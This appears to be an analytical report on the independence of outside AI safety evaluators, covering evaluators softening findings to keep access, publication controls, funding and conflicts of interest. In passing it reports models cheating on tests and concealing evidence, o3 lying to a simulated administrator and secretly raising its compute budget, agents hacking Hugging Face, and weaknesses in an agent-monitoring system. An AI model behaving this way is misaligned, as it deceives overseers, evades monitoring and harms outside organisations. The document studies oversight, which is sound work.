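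The register would also have to identify which version of the model each evaluator tested and list the main changes between versions. Otherwise, readers couldn't distinguish a developer that fixed a problem and tested again from one that sought another opinion. If two evaluators tested the same version and only one raised a concern, readers should be able to see both results.

American companies and their outgoing auditors each had to report a change of auditor. A register for AI could require developers and evaluators to do the same when their relationship ends, and also to give their reasons. A developer may have sound reasons to stop inviting an evaluator, such as the evaluator's poor security or weak methods, and the evaluator should be able to dispute them. Existing contracts would have to change. OpenAI's standard terms treat the agreement itself as confidential, so an evaluator the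 company had stopped inviting might not be free to describe the requests it had been refused.

Developers could object that a live register would reveal unreleased models and launch dates to competitors. Publishing each entry after the model's release, or after a fixed period if the company abandons the model, would address this. A regulator could hold the entries until then.

Even with complete records, there might be too few reports to settle the question statistically. Suppose developers dropped evaluators after 30% of harsh reports and 10% of mild ones. Researchers would need about 60 reports of each kind to have a good chance of detecting even that large a difference. METR, one of the most active evaluators, has published 11 partnership reports since August 2024, whereas Lennox's American study had 828 dismissals. Investigators would have to examine individual cases to learn what the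 evaluator found, what the developer knew when it chose the next evaluator, and what reasons it recorded at the time. That would require access to the company's internal messages, which a regulator or a court could demand but a researcher usually can't.

Evidence of leniency would be easier to collect. A standards body could give several evaluators the same saved copy of a model, pay them all the same and compare what they found. If some evaluators consistently missed flaws that the others caught, and developers consistently hired the ones that missed them, that would be strong evidence that developers' choice of evaluators was biasing the results. It still wouldn't prove intent, because a developer might choose a lenient evaluator for its speed or price.

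## Whether evaluators soften findings to keep their access

An evaluator can examine a developer's next unreleased model only if the developer invites it back, so an evaluator that was strict at first can grow more cautious to protect this repeat access. It can soften a finding by leaving it out, wording it more gently than the evidence warrants, or settling a doubtful point in the developer's favour. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, told Reuters in October that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

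No one has shown that an AI evaluator changed a conclusion to keep its access. The closest thing to evidence comes from METR, which admitted in two of its 2026 reports that wanting to keep developers cooperative affected its judgement about details.

### How much an evaluator stands to lose

In a simple model, an evaluator gains by softening a harsh finding if its expected loss from publishing in full exceeds the harm that softening does to its reputation. Suppose access to one developer's unreleased models is worth V a year to the evaluator, which values each further year at a fraction δ of the year before, partly because the relationship might end anyway. Access from next year onwards is then worth δV + δ²V + δ³V + …, or δV/(1−δ). If publishing the finding in full raises the chance of losing that access for good by Δq, the expected loss is Δq·δV/(1−δ).

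If an evaluator works with a single developer and value is measured in years of its work, the yearly value of access is V = 1. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, all its future access is worth 9 years of work. If reporting findings frankly adds 20 percentage points to the chance of losing that access, the expected loss is 1.8 years. For an evaluator that gets a quarter of its work from the developer, V is 0.25 and the expected loss is 0.45 years.

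| Evaluator's situation | Δq | δ | V | Gain from softening, in years of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works with one developer | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Gets a quarter of its work from this developer | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Works with one developer that rarely drops critics | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Works with one developer and expects the relationship to be short | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.47 |
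| Works with one developer and would lose access for one year only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.18 |

The expected loss to an evaluator's reputation is the chance that someone discovers the softening, multiplied by the damage discovery would do. Suppose discovery would end all the evaluator's work, for every developer. Softening then benefits the evaluator on balance only if the chance of discovery is below Δq times the developer's share of the evaluator's work. That threshold is 20% for the evaluator with one developer and 5% for the evaluator with four equal ones, so an evaluator with several developers is easier to deter. A contract that keeps drafts and redactions secret weakens deterrence for any evaluator by making discovery less likely.

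These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured Δq. Developers have invited METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI back after unwelcome findings, so Δq may be low for well-known organisations. But evaluators respond to the risk they perceive, and a small firm has more reason to worry if nobody would notice its absence.

Evaluators can value access for reasons other than money. METR takes no payment from developers, but it can't study unreleased models without their cooperation. An evaluator that cares deeply about safety may even have a stronger motive to soften its findings, since it may think the public would be worse off if nobody independent saw the next, more dangerous model. Softening one paragraph to keep its access could then seem justified. That reasoning might be right in a particular case, but readers who know that evaluators reason this way have to trust every reassuring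 report less.

The model also leaves out an incentive to be frank. A developer wants an outside evaluation partly because other people will believe it, so an evaluator known for softening findings is less useful to the developer. This incentive encourages honesty only to the extent that outsiders can tell a softened report from a frank one.

### Bias that the evaluator doesn't notice

Most evaluators probably never make the calculation that the model describes. In "Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence" (2006), Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argued that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. They called the process moral seduction. An auditor who depends on a client tends to read ambiguous figures in the client's favour while sincerely believing the reading is impartial. The threat of punishment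 does little to prevent this bias because the auditor is unaware of it.

That account concerns financial auditors, and applying it to AI evaluators is an inference. It should apply best where the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in AI evaluations. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. The model cheated in a larger share of its runs than any public model METR had tested with the same software, so the result depended on how METR counted those runs. The estimate was about 11 hours if they counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. An evaluator that published only one could have chosen the most convenient figure without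 falsifying anything.

METR thought the model's open cheating and other misbehaviour were a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment, because more worrying tendencies would probably have come to light too. A more suspicious evaluator might have put more weight on the misbehaviour itself, which included attempts to conceal evidence. METR explained its reasoning and added that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Nothing suggests that its relationship with OpenAI influenced this interpretation. But a biased evaluator could have reached the same conclusion as an unbiased one, and readers can't tell from a report's text whether bias played a part.

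### What a developer can stop an evaluator publishing

The chance that anyone discovers an evaluator softened its findings depends largely on the evaluator's contract. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 let evaluators use their results in research and academic publications, but not commercially. Evaluators also can't reveal confidential information without OpenAI's prior written permission, and they must submit the text for OpenAI's written approval. The wording implies that in some agreements OpenAI owns the results and licenses them back to the evaluator.

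The rule that outputs of unreleased models are confidential stops covering a version's results once OpenAI releases that version. It still covers results from earlier copies and from helpful-only versions, which are often the most informative about dangerous abilities. Another excerpt, apparently from a different form of agreement, ends most confidentiality duties two years after disclosure but keeps them for trade secrets.

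The excerpts don't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval or set a deadline for its answer, although the full contracts may. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results. This rules out paying evaluators more for lenient findings, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite next.

METR disclosed in a note to its GPT-5.6 Sol report that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. They had an informal understanding that the review was for confidentiality and intellectual property, and METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still thought the evaluation was an excellent step forward, and that it was very reasonable for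 developers to check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal their secrets.

A note like this is most useful if an evaluator publishes one every time. If METR always states that a review changed nothing important, readers can take a missing statement as a warning. The practice wouldn't help if the developer blocked the whole report, or if the evaluator expected an objection and left the point out of the first draft.

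The terms were stricter when METR began. METR says it had no right to disclose its findings on GPT-4 and the early Claude models outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would influence a release. It asked people not to call that work auditing.

### Two reviews at OpenAI in summer 2026

METR and Redwood Research carried out two projects at OpenAI that summer. In the longer one, from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, according to Reuters. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but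 they had not verified this.

The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The terms they had accepted let them publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently tell readers what it had redacted. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, adds that the pilot was never intended to give the public a full view of the monitoring system.

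There are good reasons to keep most of a 61-page list of weaknesses in a live safety system private. The case for withholding the severity of the findings is weaker, because readers need that information to judge the company and it would help an attacker much less. Readers of the summary can't tell whether it conveys the full report's level of concern, though nothing indicates that it doesn't. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

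The second project was the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms in unusual detail. OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of the work, and that it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides then negotiated the wording used to describe the redactions. The report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The private version contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

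OpenAI also commented on matters other than secrets, and the investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they wrote that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after the next serious incident. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting, but the investigators stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

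The footnote is the clearest evidence that this pressure exists and affects what evaluators publish. The investigators worried that a harsh report might end access for all outside researchers, not only METR. In the model, V is therefore larger than the value of access to any one evaluator. The footnote doesn't identify the passages concerned, so readers can't tell whether the judgement calls changed a few adjectives or the prominence of a major finding.

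Other parts of the episode are evidence against softening. The investigators publicly reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack. They also complained privately, in their first two drafts, about gaps in the data. OpenAI responded by inviting them back twice, which extended their time on site from two days to six, and by giving them far more complete records.

The scope may have limited the report more than the editing did. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added, about an 18-day period. They could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed that investigators of such incidents look for root causes in particular training runs and assess the remedies, but accepted that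 narrower first investigations could establish basic facts sooner.

One investigator wrote more bluntly the same week on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The joint report is more restrained, but that could be because three people had to agree on its wording and a personal blog is a place for opinions, so the contrast alone isn't evidence of softening. The post does show that an investigator could publish a stronger view without OpenAI preventing it.

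### The October negotiations

After Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluations in September, they had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. OpenAI had joined Amodei in endorsing editorial independence for evaluators, but two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. They attributed this to fears that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was having company employees watch the evaluators work. One person said Anthropic's position in some of its talks appeared to have changed by 8 October.

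Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that only firms new to the work needed its approval to publish. OpenAI said it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Those terms are less restrictive than the written approval required in its 2025 excerpts and in METR's agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have meant only embedded work, or it may have changed its practice. Reuters' sources were anonymous, and neither company has published drafts from the talks, so outsiders can't check either version.

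On 15 October Anthropic described the terms it had settled on, which Reuters summarises in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is developing three tiers. In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which they can dispute in public. In the third, they have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is in the third tier, where Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices.

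SecureBio is in the first tier. It was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Trying out a new evaluator on a small task is sensible, and SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous report. But the arrangement closely matches the situation in the model, because Anthropic will decide whether to promote SecureBio after SecureBio has judged its work. Promoting evaluators for meeting published standards on security and competence would give them the same chance to prove themselves, with less reason to please the developer.

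The table compares the terms of METR's own work, since METR has disclosed more of them than other evaluators have.

| METR's work | What the developer could keep from publication | What METR could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-4 and Claude tests (2023) | All findings | Nothing, without permission |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Any conclusion that relied on non-public information | That the clause existed and had changed no conclusions |
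| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI (July to August 2026) | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive information within it | The general terms, but not the redactions independently |
| Hugging Face investigation (July to August 2026) | Any non-public information beyond the scope and terms | Whether important information was missing |
| Embedded work at Anthropic (October 2026) | Narrowly defined confidential information | That it disputes a redaction, without revealing the content |

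Terms have improved since 2023, though unevenly. OpenAI's two summer projects with METR overlapped but had quite different rules on disclosing redactions, so the rules depended on what METR could negotiate for each. The agreements OpenAI signed in November let Apollo and Transluce describe the effect of redactions. The researchers' open letter in September had asked for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. In the model, protection from retaliation would lower Δq directly, whereas the right to publish without approval mainly makes softening easier to discover.

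### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who later criticised its November agreements. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denied sharing any intellectual property, according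 to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

In an open letter, the three also said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outsiders, and that they were not the source of a leak to The Information about new model designs. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it to an executive, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) cites the letter's claim that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

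OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and gave no further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders had no more evidence than anyone else. Neither side has published a document that would settle the dispute. A company can have a legitimate complaint about how an employee shared information even if sharing it was part of the job, but it can also use such a complaint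 as a pretext for dismissal.

Nobody in this dispute has accused METR of softening a report. The case matters because evaluators learn a great deal from employees. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and were grateful for their openness. In a post quoted by CNBC (2026), Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid their phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. If employees become wary, evaluators will hear less, and their reports will become milder without anyone softening them. An evaluator might also hold back a criticism to protect the employee who helped it find the problem, which the model leaves out.

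Korbak and Balesni both feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut METR off, but OpenAI chose METR as one of its evaluators in November.

### Harsh findings that evaluators have published

Evaluators have published many findings that developers would rather not see in the news. METR tested OpenAI's o3 for three weeks before its release in April 2025 and found that the model tried to cheat in about 1–2% of test runs, in one case by rewriting the clock that timed it. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* also describes Apollo's tests of o3. In one, the model promised not to use a certain tool, used it anyway and gave a simulated administrator a false explanation. In another, it raised its own computing budget from 100 units to 500 and concealed the change. UK AISI also reported that it had jailbroken GPT-5.5.

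Developers have sometimes published unfavourable findings themselves. OpenAI and Apollo reported in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that o3 deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information in 13% of controlled tests, and the smaller o4-mini in 8.7%. Models from Google and Anthropic behaved similarly. OpenAI also disclosed in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that CAISI had found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent.

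These findings rule out the crudest form of softening, in which evaluators publish only good news. They are weaker evidence against subtler forms. Suppose a frank evaluator describes a serious problem in 60% of its reports, an evaluator that softens its findings describes one in 40%, and a reader initially considers the two types equally likely. One report of a serious problem raises the reader's estimate of the chance that the evaluator is frank from 50% to 60%. Three in a row raise it to 77%, if the reports are independent.

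The way some of these findings were published also made them easier for developers to accept. OpenAI and Apollo's paper on deception described a training method that cut the rates to 0.4% and 0.3%, although the researchers cautioned that models' awareness of being tested might have distorted the results. OpenAI announced CAISI's findings as an example of successful cooperation. A finding that a model deceives people is also less awkward for a company when its competitors' models do the same.

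Evaluators who wanted to keep their access would be more tempted to soften criticism of the company itself, such as a finding that it had misjudged a risk or ignored its own rules. There are fewer public examples of such criticism. The monitoring pilot is one, though its details remain private. METR also examined Anthropic's own reasoning when it reviewed two sections of the company's August risk report, publishing the reviews in October and November. In the published findings described here, no evaluator concluded that a developer had placed a model it was about to sell in the wrong risk category, though the developers may have been right each time. In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR agreed with OpenAI that the model fell short of the highest risk level for AI that improves itself, relying partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared.

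Outsiders see only what has passed through this process, not the first drafts, the comments developers sent back, or the conclusions an evaluator decided weren't worth arguing over. If a developer has ever rejected an entire report, the evaluator may not be free to say so.

### How to test for softening

The most direct test would be for someone outside both organisations to compare the evaluator's first draft, the developer's comments and the published version, and sort the changes into corrections of fact, protection of secrets, and changes of emphasis only. If changes of emphasis nearly always made the developer look better, that would be strong evidence of softening. The Hugging Face report would be a good first case, because the investigators have disclosed that they edited its tone. The outside reader would have to set aside the many changes the investigators made because OpenAI gave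 them more data between drafts.

The monitoring pilot allows a simpler comparison, because a trusted reader with access to the 61-page report could say whether the public summary conveys the same level of concern, without revealing any vulnerability. The board committee that is to receive Transluce's unredacted findings could do this, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so a regulator or another evaluator with no OpenAI work would be more convincing.

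Researchers could also test for the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues described. They could give participants the same records from a real evaluation and ask for a written conclusion and a severity rating. Half the participants would be told that the developer will read their conclusion before choosing its next evaluator. Independent judges who don't know which group wrote each conclusion would grade how serious it makes the problem sound. The study would need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, so the researchers would have to recruit across the field. The experiment would show whether the prospect of access changes people's judgement, but not whether it had changed any particular report.

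A cheaper option would be to survey evaluators anonymously about whether they had ever dropped or reworded a finding because they were worried about access. In a field of a few dozen organisations, staff might doubt that their answers were really anonymous, and they couldn't report a bias they didn't know they had. The survey would still help to establish how common deliberate softening is.

OpenAI's two-year limit on some confidentiality duties may eventually make it possible to check whether a published report was softened. If METR's agreement for GPT-5 included that limit, METR could in principle publish more of its original findings from July 2027, except trade secrets and anything that still needed OpenAI's approval. Readers could then compare those findings with the report that appeared when the model was released.

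## Paid contractors and nonprofits as evaluators

Any evaluator can fear losing access to a developer's next model, and one that charges for its work can also fear losing the fee. People usually trust nonprofits more than companies because of the fee. But a nonprofit may charge fees too, a company may earn most of its money elsewhere, and donors can have interests of their own. To judge an evaluator's independence, readers need to know who pays it, what else it sells, and how its staff and donors are connected to the developer.

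### Ten evaluators compared

The table describes ten organisations as of late 2026. Legal forms and funding can change quickly in this field. A dash means that none of the sources cited here gives the information.

| Evaluator | Legal form | Who pays | Frontier developers served | Other products or services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Company | – | OpenAI | – |
| Gray Swan | Company | – | OpenAI | – |
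| SecureBio | Nonprofit | – | OpenAI, Anthropic | – |
| Faculty | Part of Accenture, a listed company | Anthropic, directly; Accenture also invests | Anthropic | Accenture's consulting, some of it built on Claude |
| Goodfire | Company | – | OpenAI | – |
| Vals AI | For-profit startup | Investors, in a $40 million round announced in August; customers: – | – | Benchmarks for industry-specific tasks |
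| Apollo Research | –, though CNBC groups it with evaluators that are mostly nonprofits | – | OpenAI, Anthropic | Watcher, a monitoring product |
| METR | Nonprofit | Donors | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon | Technical assistance to the EU's AI Office, under contract |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | – | OpenAI | – |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | No payment for its OpenAI pilot; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI | – |

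For six of the ten, these accounts don't establish who pays. OpenAI doesn't name the evaluators that decline its offer of compensation, but METR says it accepts none for its risk assessments, and Transluce says it accepts none for its pilot. SecureBio and Redwood are nonprofits, but that doesn't show whether they accept fees.

OpenAI says it offers payment because evaluators need stable funding. This is a fair point, because only organisations with other income can afford to decline payment. If the public treated every paid evaluator as compromised, only the few groups with wealthy donors would be left to do the work.

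OpenAI counts free use of its models as compensation, but METR doesn't describe it that way. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. The tokens it uses to test a developer's model are a cost of the test. Those it uses for its own research and engineering are closer to a donation, because METR would otherwise have to buy them. A developer could show how much this matters by listing in each system card which evaluators it paid, which received free use of its models, and roughly what that use was worth.

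### What developers use each kind for

Developers tend to give contractors bounded tasks. Irregular runs a set of hacking challenges and counts how many a model solves. Gray Swan tries to hijack a model with hidden instructions, and the four unnamed firms in the Astra system card looked for ways around the safeguards. This work suits a contract because it has a target and an end date, and the developer's engineers can act on the result. They can often fix a hole in a filter that a firm finds a week before launch.

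Nonprofits more often than paid contractors take on questions that no fixed set of tests can answer, such as whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers, or whether agents inside a company could escape its control. This work is hard for a contractor to price because the evaluator has to decide where to look, may change direction halfway, and may have no definite answer after several months. According to its *Updates*, METR plans to spend its new funding on this kind of work, including tracking whether AI systems are starting to improve themselves, evaluating monitoring systems and investigating incidents.

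There are many exceptions. SecureBio is a nonprofit, but its biology tests are scheduled about as tightly as any contractor's. METR and Redwood, also nonprofits, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system, a job that a security firm might do. Goodfire is a company, but its researchers study what happens inside models during training, which is not a routine service. Anthropic has also asked Faculty, a large contractor, to assess alignment, which nonprofits have mostly done until now.

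### The case for contractors

A company can raise money from investors and grow. CNBC reports that Vals AI went from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026. Accenture is far larger than any of the nonprofits and could assign more people to Anthropic than METR's team of six. METR is constrained more by hiring than by money. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the funds it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

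Contractors would have trouble hiring the kind of researchers METR needs. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. METR therefore has to employ researchers who might otherwise join a frontier developer, and compete with the developers on pay. A consulting firm can hire many capable engineers without hiring anyone who could spot a flaw in such an argument. But a startup can offer its staff shares, which could help it recruit in a way a nonprofit can't.

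Supporters of contractors can also say that commercial security firms are used to guarding clients' secrets, while METR has had some trouble with security. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers stole a key in March that let them use public models through its account, and that attackers later probed its internet-facing systems. After an investigation with outside consultants, METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information. These incidents are weak evidence that contractors are safer, because METR chose to publish them and the accounts cited here include no comparable disclosures from any contractor.

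A contract with clear deliverables also tells the developer what it will get and when, so it can plan a release around the work. But an evaluator who delivers exactly what the developer ordered will rarely find a problem the developer hadn't thought of. For example, Irregular could run all 226 of its hacking challenges on Astra without learning whether OpenAI staff read the alerts when an agent misbehaves.

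### The case against contractors

The main objection to paid contractors is that they need to keep their customers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University described an evaluator's worry that it would lose business after a report that made the company look bad.

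Investors can increase this pressure. Suppose a hypothetical startup earns $10 million a year, $3 million of it from one developer, and investors value the startup at 15 times its revenue. Losing the developer would cost the startup $3 million a year in fees and cut its value by about $45 million. Founders who own a third of the shares would be about $15 million poorer on paper. A nonprofit's leaders own no shares, so losing a client can't cost them money in this way. A firm with many customers outside AI would be much less exposed than this startup. None of the companies in the table has published its share of revenue from frontier developers, which would show how exposed it is.

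An evaluator's other business with a developer can create a larger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee, as Accenture's work selling Claude does. Anthropic's payments to Accenture also drew criticism. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic cited urgency, which explains why it paid an evaluator. It explains less well why Anthropic chose a firm with so much other business at stake, since Anthropic was also talking to nonprofits that planned to use their own money.

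Apollo Research may have a less obvious conflict of interest. Its website offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and one of its tasks at OpenAI is to judge whether monitoring would detect a model's subversive reasoning. If Apollo sells Watcher to companies that run AI agents, a finding that existing monitoring is weak could help its sales, which would bias it towards harshness. This concern is based on the product alone, and nothing suggests that it has affected Apollo's work. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI on training meant to stop models from scheming, so it now examines a field in which the two have collaborated.

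### Irregular and the tests that reached real targets

Irregular has tested OpenAI's models since o3 in 2025, one of the longer public records among the contractors. It publishes some of its own results rather than leaving publication to the client. OpenAI says it reviewed Irregular's GPT-5 assessment for confidentiality and accuracy before publication, as it did with reports by METR and Apollo.

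In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The accounts cited here don't establish what part, if any, Irregular had in these incidents, so the incidents can't count for or against its record. After an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR said in August that it had no evidence so far of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update.

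After these incidents, developers also need evaluators whose test environments can contain the model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that its incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. That explanation puts the blame on whoever set up the test. If an outside contractor did that, it would have a reason to blame the model instead, but also a reason not to, because it would want to keep the client. Someone who had no part in the test should therefore investigate, as METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face break-in.

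### The case for nonprofits and METR's money

An evaluator that charges developers no fee doesn't lose income when one of them drops it. METR is the clearest example, because a developer could end its access but not its ability to pay its staff. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a joint funding initiative housed at the nonprofit TED. The project committed about $38 million to METR and the research organisation RAND together, as RAND (2024) announced in October 2024. METR received $13.6 million in total contributions that year. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

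The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors often pay commitments over several years. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled the $71 million to get an annual rate of $142 million, which probably overstates what METR will have available each year. Even so, METR is unusually secure for an evaluator, because it has so many donors that losing one shouldn't threaten its work. Its named donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

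Evaluators funded by donations still face pressure to keep developers cooperative, because even a nonprofit with $71 million has to ask developers for access to their models. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work on unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR, speaking of evaluators in general, that developers "have all the bargaining power".

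Donors also choose which organisations grow. Some of METR's backers belong to the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to give where they expect to do the most good. Parts of the movement regard advanced AI as a possible catastrophe. An evaluator funded by people with that fear might raise money more easily after an alarming report. This is also an inference, and it suggests the opposite bias from the one METR's critics usually allege.

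### David Sacks's charge and METR's reply

David Sacks, who has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, was criticizing Anthropic well before that. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he accused its co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the dispute reflected a real disagreement about the technology. Sacks's hostility to Anthropic is a reason to check his claim about METR, but METR's own disclosures confirm part of it.

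METR has disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Barnes previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Gyges (2026) makes the most detailed case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from examining Anthropic, because accountants can't audit people they have lived with or had a relationship with.

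METR's ties to investors are less direct. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off in 2023. Coefficient Giving's main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who put their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. The grant-maker's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges says that METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, but that its latest funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects, but concedes he can't prove, that everyone expected the money to reach METR. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it makes up about 14%.

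METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. These rules bar payments from Anthropic, but Sacks's charge is about ties, and the rules don't exclude money from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its supporters, but its list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, so outsiders can't trace every donation to its source.

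A stronger version of the charge spread widely in September, when Kevin Bass, who writes a newsletter, claimed that Anthropic's rising value enriches the foundations that support METR, and that METR in return gives Anthropic curiously positive reviews. Protos reported the claim without verifying it. The first part is at least possible. Forbes estimated that Moskovitz and Tuna donated a stake of at most 0.8% of Anthropic. A 0.8% stake would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving says the shares did not literally go to his organisation.

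Bass's claim about METR's reviews has much less support. For the money to influence a report, METR's staff would have to expect that a mild review would raise Anthropic's value, that a foundation would gain from this, and that the foundation would pass some of the gain on to them. That is a long and uncertain chain for an organisation with many other donors. Friendship and a shared outlook could affect METR's judgement much more directly, so the staff ties are the more serious part of Sacks's charge.

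METR's published work on Anthropic doesn't show whether METR is impartial toward the company. In March, METR found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitors. It has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, and Mowshowitz summarises one of these reviews as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low. Either an impartial or a friendly reviewer could reach that conclusion. A better test would compare how METR treats Anthropic and OpenAI, where its staff may have fewer friends, when it examines the same question with the same access. So far, METR's work at the two companies has differed too much for that comparison.

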